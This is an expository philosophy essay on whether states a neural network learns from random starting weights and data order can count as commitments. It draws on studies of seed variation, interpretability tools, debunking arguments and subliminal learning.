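# Whether a state that arose by chance can be a commitment

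## Commitments, learned states and where chance enters

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Suppose that two networks of the same design learn from the same text but start with different random weights. They finish with different weights, yet both affirm that the Earth is round when asked. The state behind each answer depends partly on the text and partly on chance. Some conclude that a state with such an origin is a by-product of training that plays no role in what the network does, and so cannot be a belief or a commitment. Others reply that a state's origin doesn't determine what it does now, and that many human beliefs have accidental histories too.

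Networks like these exist. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports fifty training runs of small language models, which are networks that predict how a text continues. The models come in five sizes, and the ten runs at each size differ only in their random choices. The question about the Earth is an illustration, not one of the paper's tests.

A commitment, in the working sense used here, is a state that a system relies on in inference and action, keeps under irrelevant pressure and can revise for reasons. A network relies on its state about the Earth's shape if that state also affects answers to questions that never mention roundness, such as why a ship's hull disappears before its mast, or why the shortest flight from London to Tokyo passes so far north. The state withstands irrelevant pressure if the answer stays the same when the question is reworded or the user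 is merely annoyed. The network can revise the state for reasons if a good account of the planet's measurements changes its answer from "a sphere" to "a sphere slightly flattened at the poles". A network that only produced the word "round" after one familiar phrase would have a verbal habit rather than a commitment.

Carrying information does not make a state a commitment either. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can learn about the world from a dictionary, and about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although the snow knows nothing about wildlife.

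Philosophers also use "commitment" more strictly. It can mean a normative status that a person must answer for, so that others may ask for reasons and object to contradictions. It can also mean a resolve that someone forms by choosing, as when a smoker decides to quit. A network could meet the working definition without having a commitment in either of these senses.

### How a language model gets its states

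A network consists of layers of simple units, and the weight on each connection fixes how strongly one unit affects the next. Before training, the program fills in the weights with random numbers, a step called initialisation. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, describe a common recipe in which the program draws each weight from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width depends on how many connections run into the layer. The starting weights are random because, if all the units in a layer started with equal weights, they would receive the same corrections and never come to do different things.

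The long first stage of training, pretraining, consists of guessing the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, a 2026 essay for general readers, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and ___". The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If "sugar" had a probability of 0.1, the error is about 2.3; at a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7. From a batch of such passages the program works out which small change to each weight would reduce the average error, and makes that change. In symbols:

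w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t), B(t))

Here w(t) stands for all the weights after t corrections, B(t) for the batch of text at that step, g for the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest, and η for a small step size. Real programs add refinements, but the principle is the same. In the PolyPythias runs, the program made about 143,000 corrections, each on a batch of roughly two million tokens. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a page for the public, similarly describes guesses that are largely random early in training and improve through slight adjustments to the weights.

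Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage that Millière and Buckner (2026) call posttraining in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Posttraining uses both sample conversations and feedback. For the feedback, people rate the model's answers, developers use the ratings to train a second model that scores answers, and the training program adjusts the original model's weights towards answers with higher scores. Hofweber and colleagues stress that raters can reward truthfulness as well as helpfulness or brevity. The state behind "the Earth is round" may therefore reflect training towards true answers as well as the earlier training towards likely ones.

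After that, developers normally leave the weights fixed. A user's question sets off a pattern of activity through the layers, and the weights shape this pattern. A learned state is a lasting feature of the weights, or the pattern of activity those weights produce, that carries information or guides output. Such a state need not be in any one place. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, gives the example of a network that recognises cats, and locates the ability in the whole network rather than in a single unit or layer. Fixed weights also limit revision. If a user's argument changes the model's answer, only the activity during that conversation has changed, and the model uses the same weights to answer the next user.

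### Where chance enters training

Chance enters the formula in two obvious places. The starting weights, w(0), are drawn at random, and the program usually shuffles the text, so chance also decides which passages make up each batch and when the batch arrives. Training whose result depends on chance in these ways is called stochastic training. Summers and Dinneen list further sources of chance. Some programs switch off randomly chosen units at each step, a technique called dropout, and programs for image networks often flip or crop the training pictures at random. Even the arithmetic can vary, because computers round numbers and chips that do many sums at once may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the last digits of the total.

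A computer generates its random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the random seed. Repeating a run with the same seed gives the same draws, and changing the seed gives new ones. A single seed often controls several things. In the models of van der Wal and colleagues, it sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Because their program shuffles whole documents before packing them into training sequences, a new seed also changes which pieces of text are next to each other. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the effects of starting weights and data order by using variants of one PolyPythias model that differ in only one of the two. The two may interact, though. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) crossed the starting weights and data orders of ten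 seeds, with one run for each pairing, and found that good results depended on the combination.

Fixing the seed does not always reproduce a training run. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), repeat runs with everything held constant agreed completely on ordinary processors, but on graphics chips, the usual hardware for training, their weights diverged within 100 steps. How much such noise matters seems to vary with the setting. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight in small networks by the smallest amount the computer can represent, the finished networks varied nearly as much as they did from all the other sources of variation combined. *The FID Lottery* (2026), on image generators, traces the spread between runs to the intended random draws, not to numerical noise.

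A training run is predictable given the seed and perfectly repeatable hardware. Its random draws count as chance here because they are unrelated to the subject matter. The choice between seed 3 and seed 4, for example, has nothing to do with the shape of the Earth. The training text, by contrast, does bear on whether the answer is true, because both networks in the opening example learned from sentences whose writers mostly had good grounds for thinking that the Earth is round.

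### Chance in the finished model's answers

Chance also enters when someone uses the model, which is easy to confuse with chance in training. As Havlík notes, a network with fixed weights in theory gives the same output for the same input. That output is a list of probabilities, and a program picks a token from it, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling. If the network gives "round" a probability of 0.95 and "spherical" 0.04, a few answers in a hundred attempts will read differently, even though the weights haven't changed. A different training seed produces a different network with its own probabilities.

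Developers can switch sampling off by setting a parameter, the temperature, to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token. Even then the answers may vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large language model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because traffic on the server changed how many requests it handled together, which affected the order in which it added numbers and therefore how it rounded them. After the researchers replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 texts were identical.

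Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are correct. Varied wording is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a settled state on a subject. Here the variation also cannot show anything about the training seed, because one set of weights produced every answer. The constant date of birth does not establish a commitment either, because a verbal habit would be just as constant.

### What a state came from and what it does

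Someone brings a stone home from the beach and uses it to hold a door open. The stone's causal history is the chain of events that produced it and brought it there, including the waves, the tide and the route the person happened to walk. Its functional role is what it does now, which is to keep the door open when a draught pushes at it, through its weight and the roughness of the floor. The stone's grey colour is caused by its minerals but makes no difference to the door. The colour is therefore epiphenomenal with respect to the door, meaning that other things cause it but it has no effect on the behaviour in question. The definition has to specify a behaviour because the colour does affect other things, such as how easily someone can find the stone at dusk. The weight and the colour have the same accidental history, but only the weight helps to hold the door open.

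Trott speaks of causal histories in this way when he writes about how models got their weights. The functional role of a network's state covers what causes the state, what it combines with and what it causes. In Millière and Buckner's example from grammar, a network's activity may carry the information that the subject of a sentence is plural, but this information may still be "merely epiphenomenal" if the verb the network produces does not depend on it. If removing the information makes the network produce verbs that no longer agree with their subjects, that is evidence that the network was using it.

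### Three questions that can have different answers

Arguments about chance and commitment often conflate whether a system has a commitment, what the commitment is about, and whether the system should keep it.

Suppose a network's training text often repeated the old story that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China. The network uses this claim to answer questions about space travel and the size of the wall. It keeps the claim when a user complains without giving evidence, but drops it for the rest of the conversation when a user supplies the astronauts' own reports. This is a commitment under the working definition, though the network should not keep it, because the claim is false.

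It is harder to settle what the commitment is about. The natural answer is the wall and the Moon, but Millière and Buckner describe a dispute over whether learning to predict text can, by itself, give a state the function of tracking anything outside text. If it cannot, a state that came from pretraining alone might concern only what people write about the wall. Someone could accept that view and still agree that the network relies on the state.

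Having a bad commitment is also different from having none. Hofweber and colleagues contrast a toaster, to which the norms of rationality do not apply, with a person who has contradictory beliefs and so falls short of norms that do apply. The network with the story about the wall is like the person. Its claim is false, which is a reason to correct the claim but not a sign that the network lacks a commitment. A true and well-supported sentence might also leave a trace in the weights that affects none of the network's answers. In that case there would be something worth keeping but no commitment.

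Chance can matter to one of these questions and not to another. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether the pages with the story went into the training text. Anyone who learned of the toss would have a reason to distrust the claim, but the network would rely on it just as much as if an editor had chosen the pages carefully.

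## The argument that states produced by chance do nothing

The objection from chance has five steps:

1. A network's learned state depends partly on chance, through the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. With another seed, training would have produced another state.
3. So the state is not there for a reason.
4. So the state does no work in what the network does.
5. So the state is not a commitment.

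The last step of the argument is valid, because under the working definition a system relies on its commitments, and no system can rely on a state that does nothing. The states do depend on chance, although how much the finished states differ between seeds has to be measured. The two inferences in between are mistaken. The first is that a state with an accidental origin has no reason behind it, and the second is that a state with no reason behind it has no effect.

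### Who holds which part

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that a trained network depends partly on chance, and calls this the "Initialization Argument". Training starts from random weights, which the text, the developers and other outside factors do not completely determine. These starting weights influence the finished ones, so outside factors do not completely determine the finished network either. To support the claim about influence, Søgaard imagines a climber in the Himalayas who only knows how to reach the nearest mountain top, so where the climber ends up depends on where they start. Training likewise finds a good set of weights near its starting point, which may not be the best set overall.

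Søgaard does not conclude that the resulting states do nothing. He argues against the view that a model's words refer to things purely because of outside links, such as the chain of people who passed on a name. He objects that chance leaves traces inside the network that one can find only by examining its internal states. He also holds that models use those states to draw inferences. He allows that networks with different seeds may not differ in any relevant way, since some research suggests that they very often organise what they learn similarly.

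The worry that states do nothing has a different source. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether the states that researchers identify inside a network might be epiphenomenal. They ask because a second program that reads the network's activity may pick up information that the network itself never uses, which has nothing to do with seeds. They treat the question as experimental and cite experiments in which changing such a state changed the output. Neither work contains the whole argument from chance to the absence of commitment or supports its conclusion.

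### How an accident can have effects

A stone from a beach got its weight by accident, but its weight can still hold a door open. Similarly, a network's state could affect what the network does even if the state were there for no reason.

A state that arose by chance probably also exists for a reason. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection. Mutations are random, yet a mutation that thickens an animal's fur may spread because warmer animals leave more offspring. The fur is then there for a reason, though it first appeared by accident. Training relies less on chance than evolution does, because the program adjusts the weights to reduce error instead of depending on random changes. Søgaard makes a similar point about the starting weights. They make an enormous range of networks possible, and a model may benefit from "accidentally stumbling upon" a useful capacity within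 that range.

Søgaard describes two models, A and B, that learn from the same data with different random starting weights. Both complete "Benny slams the ___" with "door", but A relies on an association between slamming and doors, and B on an association between Benny and doors. Søgaard argues that A seems to understand better than B, although both have the same outside links to the text. The example also counts against the objection from chance, because chance settled which association each model acquired, and that association produces the model's answer. Given "Maria slams the ___", A would still favour "door", while B would lack the name it relies on. Given "Benny paints the ___", B would favour "door" whether or not it suited the rest of the sentence.

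### The seed affects the output only through the weights

Let Y be the network's output, x the input, θ the final weights and s the training seed. Then:

P(Y | x, θ, s) = P(Y | x, θ)

Someone who knows the input and the final weights can't predict the output any better by also learning the seed.

The formula holds because of how a finished network runs. The program computes the output from the input, the weights and whatever chance enters during use, such as the random draws in sampling. If u stands for that later chance, the output is Y = f(x, θ, u), and the seed does not appear in f. For any particular output y, therefore:

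P(Y = y | x, θ, s) = P(f(x, θ, u) = y | x, θ, s) = P(f(x, θ, u) = y | x, θ)

The last step assumes that u is independent of s once the input and weights are known. That assumption would fail if an operator reused the training seed to sample the answers, because the seed would then help predict the draws. The formula also takes the design of the network as given.

The seed can be informative to someone who doesn't have the weights. Suppose that seed 3 produced model A and seed 4 produced model B. Someone who has studied both models and hears only that a network came from seed 3 can predict how it will complete the sentence about Maria. If they also had the weights, they could run the network, and knowing the seed would not improve their prediction.

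The same reasoning applies when a researcher intervenes on an internal state. Write do(z = c) for setting the state z to the value c from outside:

P(Y | do(z = c), x, θ, s) = P(Y | do(z = c), x, θ)

A state is idle with respect to an output if setting it to different values never changes that output's probability. Whether a state is idle therefore depends on the network's design, weights and inputs, not on how the weights came about. If an engineer typed in exactly the weights that a random seed had produced, the two networks would have the same idle states.

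The formula does not show that any particular state affects an answer, because θ includes both weights that matter to a given answer and weights that don't. It also describes only behaviour, so philosophers who think that a state's history determines what the state is about can accept it.

A sceptic about commitments is sometimes right when chance enters during use rather than training. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a user asks a language model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and to reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7". The prompt and the word "DONE" completely determine the model's state at the end of the first turn. If the user repeats the game with the same questions and gets 7 once and 3 the next time, the difference first arose when the program drew a token, so it doesn't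 show that the model had made two different hidden choices. Removing the random draw wouldn't show an early choice either, because the later question adds new text and produces a new state before the model answers. The number here is a product of chance with no earlier commitment behind it, but the seed used in training is not the reason.

### A toy network

A network with a single internal unit is enough to separate chance from idleness. The unit z has the value +1 if some fact holds and −1 if it does not. The weight from z to the output is 4, and the network reports a probability that the fact holds:

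output = σ(4z), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If the fact holds, the output is σ(4), or about 0.982. If it doesn't, the output is σ(−4), or about 0.018.

Now suppose a second seed produces a network with both signs reversed. Its unit z′ is −1 when the fact holds and +1 when it doesn't, and its output weight is −4. Since −4 times −1 is 4, the output is again 0.982 when the fact holds and 0.018 when it doesn't. The two networks behave identically, although their internal states are opposites.

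Finally, give the first network another unit, h, which is also +1 if the fact holds and −1 if it does not, but whose output weight is 0. The output, σ(4z + 0·h), is unchanged. To compare the three units, a researcher can present a case in which the fact holds and reverse the sign of one unit, leaving everything else alone.

| Unit | Value when the fact holds | Output weight | Output before the change | Output after the change |
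|---|---|---|---|---|
| z, first seed | +1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| z′, second seed | −1 | −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| h, first seed | +1 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 |

Chance helped to produce all three units, but only h is idle, so the role of chance in producing a unit doesn't show whether it is idle. Neither does the information the unit carries, because a person could learn whether the fact held as surely from h as from z.

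Training explains why the signs in the second network match. Suppose that z responds to the fact through an incoming weight, a, and affects the output through an outgoing weight, w. When the fact holds and the output is too low, the program adjusts w in the direction of z's sign and a in the direction of w's sign. If both weights start slightly above zero, both grow. If both start slightly below zero, both become more negative. Either way, their product rises and the error falls. Chance determines whether the weights end up positive or negative, but correcting errors makes their signs agree. So no minus sign in the second network is justified on its own, but there is a good reason why they occur together.

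The idle unit is an extreme case. Ordinary training would push h's output weight away from zero while errors remained, because h carries useful information. But a program that deletes small weights to save memory could leave such a unit behind. In real networks, only intervening on a state can show whether it is more like z or more like h. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), for example, reports tests on 19 language models trained to follow instructions, in which removing one direction of internal activity eliminated the pull of a model's earlier answer on its later ones.

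Because z affects one output of the toy network, the example refutes the inference that a state does nothing if it arose by chance. To be a commitment, z would still have to meet the rest of the definition, and the example does not test whether z would withstand pressure or change for a reason.

### When training already explains the behaviour

A sceptic can drop the claim that states produced by chance do nothing, and argue instead that a model's training history explains what it writes without any need to mention mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses arguments of this kind. If a model writes that it feels sad, for example, the sceptic can reply that its training text contained many descriptions of sadness and it learned to continue such text, so there seems to be no need to suppose that it feels anything. A sceptic may also appeal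 to how the model runs now. If it produces every sentence by predicting the next token, there seems to be no need to suppose that it believes what it appears to assert.

Debunking arguments like these use a behaviour's causal history to remove the reason for attributing it to a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues set two tests for them. The debunking explanation must be incompatible with the explanation in terms of mental states, and it must be the better of the two.

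It is hard to show that two explanations of the same action compete. A neuroscientist might explain why a man takes an umbrella by describing what happens in his brain, while his wife might say he believes it will rain. Most people see no conflict between these explanations, but some philosophers do, because they think that the physical causes of a movement leave nothing for a belief to add. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that anyone who uses similar reasoning against language models must either apply it to people as well or explain why the two cases differ.

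Explanations from training face a similar difficulty. "Predicting the next token" covers a huge variety of tasks. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is ___", a network has to solve a small logic problem, or at least do something that gives the same result. Training on such examples might or might not teach it to reason, so we can't tell whether it reasons just from knowing that it learned by prediction.

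The objection from chance fails the competition test for a simpler reason. In the toy network, the seed helps to explain why z′ is negative when the fact holds, and z′ explains why the output is 0.982. The two explanations cover successive steps in one causal chain, so they don't compete.

Grzankowski and colleagues concede that some debunking explanations do compete. First-person reports of experience in the training text plausibly fully explain why a model can write such reports, and this explanation competes with the suggestion that the model is conscious. This is less of a problem for commitment in the working sense, which is defined by what a state does. An intervention can reveal what a state does, but a change in the output does not reveal whether the model felt anything.

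Where two explanations do compete, sceptics usually prefer the one from training because it is simpler and doesn't involve mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides the matter only if the explanations are otherwise equally good. Their example is the Sally-Anne task, which tests whether someone can keep track of another person's false belief. In the usual version, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the right answer is that Sally will look where she left it. If a model passes because it can represent what other people believe, it should also pass quite different tests of that ability. The explanation that it learned to predict text from a broad range of data gives no such prediction, because it fits any answer the model might give.

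A sceptic might answer that the explanation from training does predict that the model will fail when someone changes small details of the story. Grzankowski and colleagues think this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. Training on text is consistent with both that hypothesis and its opposite.

This reply works against explanations as general as "it was trained on text", but a more specific explanation could pass both tests. Suppose the training text repeated one sentence about ships' hulls and the curve of the Earth thousands of times, and a network answered correctly in those words but failed on every rewording. Copying would explain the correct answer and predict the failures, and we would have no reason to credit the network with a commitment about the Earth's shape. To make this case, a sceptic would need to know both the training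 text and the pattern of mistakes, and the random seed would be irrelevant.

### When the history is of the wrong kind

Another group of debunking arguments is meant to rule out mental states altogether. On this view, some mental states require a certain kind of history that language models lack, so those states cannot explain what the models do, whether or not a simpler explanation is available.

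The best-known example is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). When people talk, they intend to communicate something, rely on common ground with their listeners and keep track of what those listeners have in mind. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text has no such intention behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine cannot share thoughts either. Readers find meaning in the text because they bring their own habits of interpretation to it.

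The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. The terms "haphazardly" and "stochastic" describe how a model combines words, so this is not the objection from chance, though the wording may make it look like one. Bender and colleagues' historical complaint is about the training data, not random starting weights, and it would apply just as much if every network started from the same weights.

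Bender and her colleagues also had evidence from tests. Language models of the time scored well on exams in reading and common sense, but when researchers removed accidental clues from the questions, they found that the models had been exploiting those clues. This evidence has nothing to do with how the models' states arose. It comes from the period of BERT and GPT-3, two early language models, and later models need tests of their own. Bender (2026) recalls in *Stochastic Parrots* that she and her colleagues wrote the paper in the autumn of 2020, about two years before ChatGPT, when people mostly did not use language models to produce text. She still uses the phrase "stochastic parrots" for models that people use to produce text.

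The first of two objections that Grzankowski and colleagues make to arguments of this type is that the claim about what models lack may be false. A network might learn to represent people's intentions while predicting what they write, or during posttraining, when a second model scores its answers by estimating what people prefer. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a network could acquire knowledge of the world in a similar way, since some grasp of physics would help it predict the text of a physics book. These are reasons to think that such states could arise from training on text, but they leave open whether the states did arise in a particular network.

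The other objection concerns what each mental state requires. For example, one exclusion argument holds that language models cannot feel pain because pain requires a body. Language models do lack bodies, but researchers disagree about whether consciousness requires one. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore place the burden of proof on whoever claims that a certain history is necessary. This seems fair for the working sense of commitment, which sets no condition on history. Someone who prefers a definition with such a condition needs to argue for it, and the fact that the state arose from a random seed is not an argument for that definition.

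### What a defender of the objection can still maintain

Someone who sympathises with the objection can fall back on a claim about evidence. Users of commercial models rarely have access to the weights, so they cannot apply the screening-off formula directly, and they may reasonably use what they know about training to guess what goes on inside. But the mere fact of a random start is useless for this purpose. It is as true of networks whose states do work as of networks whose states are idle. If W stands for "the state works", I for "the state is idle" and R for "training began from random weights", then among networks that all began this way:

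P(R | W) = P(R | I) = 1

Learning R therefore leaves the odds of W against I exactly where they were.

If a state appears under some seeds and not others, and every network does the task equally well, the task does not require that state. This may seem more promising as evidence that the state does nothing, but the state may still be essential in the networks that have it. A commuter who takes the bus could have taken the train, but would not get to work if the bus broke down halfway. In the toy network, too, the task doesn't require a positive z, but reversing z ruins the answer.

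A defender has a stronger case for saying that having effects is not enough to make a state a commitment. Model B's association between Benny and doors has effects, but it is a poor candidate for a commitment because it amounts to a verbal habit triggered by one name. Grzankowski and colleagues claim only that people may ascribe beliefs to language models in an undemanding sense, on which a belief is an internal state with the right content and causal role. They accept that this may be an incomplete theory of human belief. A sceptic can therefore grant that a network has such states and deny that they are beliefs in any richer sense.

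Even if a system's internal states affect what it does, the system may still lack commitments in the stricter, normative sense. Bender and colleagues propose that one way to recognise communicative intent is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Suppose a shop's chatbot promises a refund, and a researcher shows which internal state led to the promise. The customer will still hold the shop to the promise, and if the shop accepts responsibility, the commitment in this stricter sense belongs to the shop.

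## What changes when a network is trained from a different random start

The objection from chance assumes that training with a different random seed would have produced a different state. Researchers can test this by training the same kind of network on the same data with several seeds. The result depends on whether they compare the networks' weights or their outputs. The weights differ, but the outputs are mostly the same for ordinary cases and sometimes very different for unusual ones.

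### What stays the same

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". Every copy began with the same pretrained weights, and the copies differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, and on 72% of the examples the copies were either all right or all wrong.

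Most of what these copies had learned came from the same pretraining, which probably explains much of the agreement. In the fifty PolyPythias runs, each new seed changed the starting weights and the data order for the whole of pretraining. Van der Wal and colleagues still found that models of the same size had similar scores on multiple-choice tests. The only two clear exceptions were among the ten largest models, and in both runs the training error had suddenly jumped. The models also learned at a similar pace, and information about grammar and topic became easy to read off their internal activity at about the same point in training, whichever seed they had.

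Similar scores don't guarantee the same answers, since two people can both get 60% in an exam by answering different questions correctly. Van der Wal's team therefore also measured agreement on individual questions, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa stayed near 0.5 from about the 10,000th correction. If chance agreement were 25%, as it might be with four options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean the models agreed on 62.5% of the questions. The largest of these models has only 410 million weights, and bigger models that know more of the answers might agree more often.

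Some stated preferences are stable too, at least trivial ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how likely small language models with different seeds were to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with each of 46 animals. The ranking varied from model to model, but "dog" was always in the top two. In the models with 160 million weights, the animals studied further had probabilities of only about 0.1% to 1.2%. The consistently high rank of "dog" looks more like a regularity in the training text than a firm preference in any of the models.

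### What the seed can decide

McCoy's team also tested the BERT copies on sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The low-scoring copies had still done well on the ordinary test, presumably because the shortcut rarely leads to mistakes there.

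*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using grammar, and the others as treating a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. It also cites evidence that the weights of these two groups lie in separate regions of low error, with higher error between them. The training examples allowed either way of judging sentences, and small random choices seem to have determined which one each copy learned.

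Copies trained from different seeds can score differently on a test partly because its particular questions happen to suit some copies better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT, on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller size, error rates on the test had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated spread in the models' underlying quality was only 0.21 points. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the spread came from differences in underlying quality. The gap on the swapped sentences is much wider than any of these figures, and the separate valleys are further evidence that it reflects a real difference between the copies.

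The same caution applies to evidence on whether seeds alter a model's social attitudes. Van der Wal and his colleagues measured how often their models preferred stereotyped sentences about men and women, and how often they preferred male words to female ones. The scores varied widely between seeds, but the researchers attribute this to weaknesses in the tests, such as too few or badly written questions, rather than to real differences in bias. Their results therefore don't establish that a new seed gives a model a different attitude.

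### Different weights, similar organisation

Even tiny differences early in training can lead to very different weights. Tang and colleagues discovered this by accident when they examined some published PolyPythias models that were supposed to differ from an original model only in their starting weights. The models started with different weights, but after the first step their weights matched the original's exactly, apparently because the training program had reset them. The discarded weights had affected only the program's record of the first correction, which influenced the size and direction of later ones. Yet by the end of training these models were about as far from the original as models that had read the data in another order. The fault also matters for studies that used these models to separate the effect of starting weights from that of data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training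 Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* made such a comparison and may be affected.

Some differences between weights don't affect behaviour. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A layer of 1,000 units can be in any of 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 orders, a number with 2,568 digits, and the random start helps determine which one the network ends up with. Comparing two networks weight by weight would count all these orders as different.

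Researchers can instead compare how networks arrange what they have learned. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation, which we can think of as a point in space. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations of different networks grow more alike as the networks get larger, and converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and thought it held even between image and text networks.

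*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Common measures of overall similarity give unrelated networks a score above zero, and the score rises as the lists of numbers that represent each input get longer. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers often report only the best match between a layer in one network and a layer in the other. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best match tends to be closer in the larger networks even if every resemblance is accidental.

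To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that one network's representation of a cat might be paired with the other's representation of a bridge. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, on many such shuffles and checked whether the real score was higher than the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. If one network places cats closest to dogs, another tends to do so too, although the distances may differ. By chance, two networks would share a fraction k/(n − 1) of each item's k nearest neighbours among n items. For 10 neighbours among 1,001 items, that is 1%, regardless of the networks' size.

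How to interpret this contrast is still unsettled. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures of neighbours and of overall similarity differ both in scale and in what they compare. The agreement also has more than one possible cause. Photographs and captions both come from people, so networks might converge on how people record the world rather than on the world itself. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work, including a 2025 study by Raugel and colleagues, links convergence to the training data as well as to model size and training length. On any of these explanations, the agreement comes from something other than the seed.

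### A tool with a seed of its own

Comparisons between networks can also go wrong because the tools for looking inside them depend on chance. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. A feature might be active on percent signs or on words such as "often".

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of one small language model, using the same data in the same order. The language model's weights stayed fixed, and only the autoencoders' random starting weights differed. The researchers paired each of the roughly 32,000 features in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the two features were similar enough. Only 42% of the features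 were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared 30% of them.

Both tools found a feature for adverbs of frequency. Only one found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that feature was easy to interpret, so the other tool had missed more than noise. Other designs of the tool gave more consistent results, but Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of what the model uses.

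None of this variation was in the language model. Suppose a researcher applies the tool to two networks with different training seeds and finds a feature for the shape of the Earth in only one of them. The networks may really differ, or the tool may have missed the feature in one. Running the tool several times on each network would help tell these possibilities apart.

### Traces of the starting weights

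In some cases the starting weights have a lasting and useful effect. Frankle and Carbin showed this in 2018 with small networks that classify images. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, returned the remaining ones to their original random values and trained again. The reduced network often learned as well as the full one. When they gave the remaining weights new random values instead, it usually learned less well. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large random network contains small parts whose starting values happen to suit them for learning the task.

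In a 2025 study of subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model, the student, on them. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often, even though the training sequences didn't mention owls. In their experiments, this worked reliably only when the teacher and student had the same starting point.

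A simplified calculation explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that both models begin with weights θ₀, and that the teacher acquires its preference through a small change d to those weights. Let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. If the student learns by reducing the square of this difference, its first correction is about η·JᵀJ·d, where η is the step size. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply this correction by d:

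d · (η·JᵀJ·d) = η·|J·d|²

Because a square can't be negative, the student moves at least partly towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. A student trained from a different random start also has other differences from the teacher to correct, and this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction, such as one to love cats, shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction. In that particular network, the same shift also makes some numbers slightly more likely. When the student trains on these numbers, it can predict them better if its own activity shifts in the same direction, so training gradually builds in that shift. The shift then affects the student's other answers, including which animal it names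 as its favourite. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a similar account, in which a slight bias in the teacher's numbers accumulates over the student's training.

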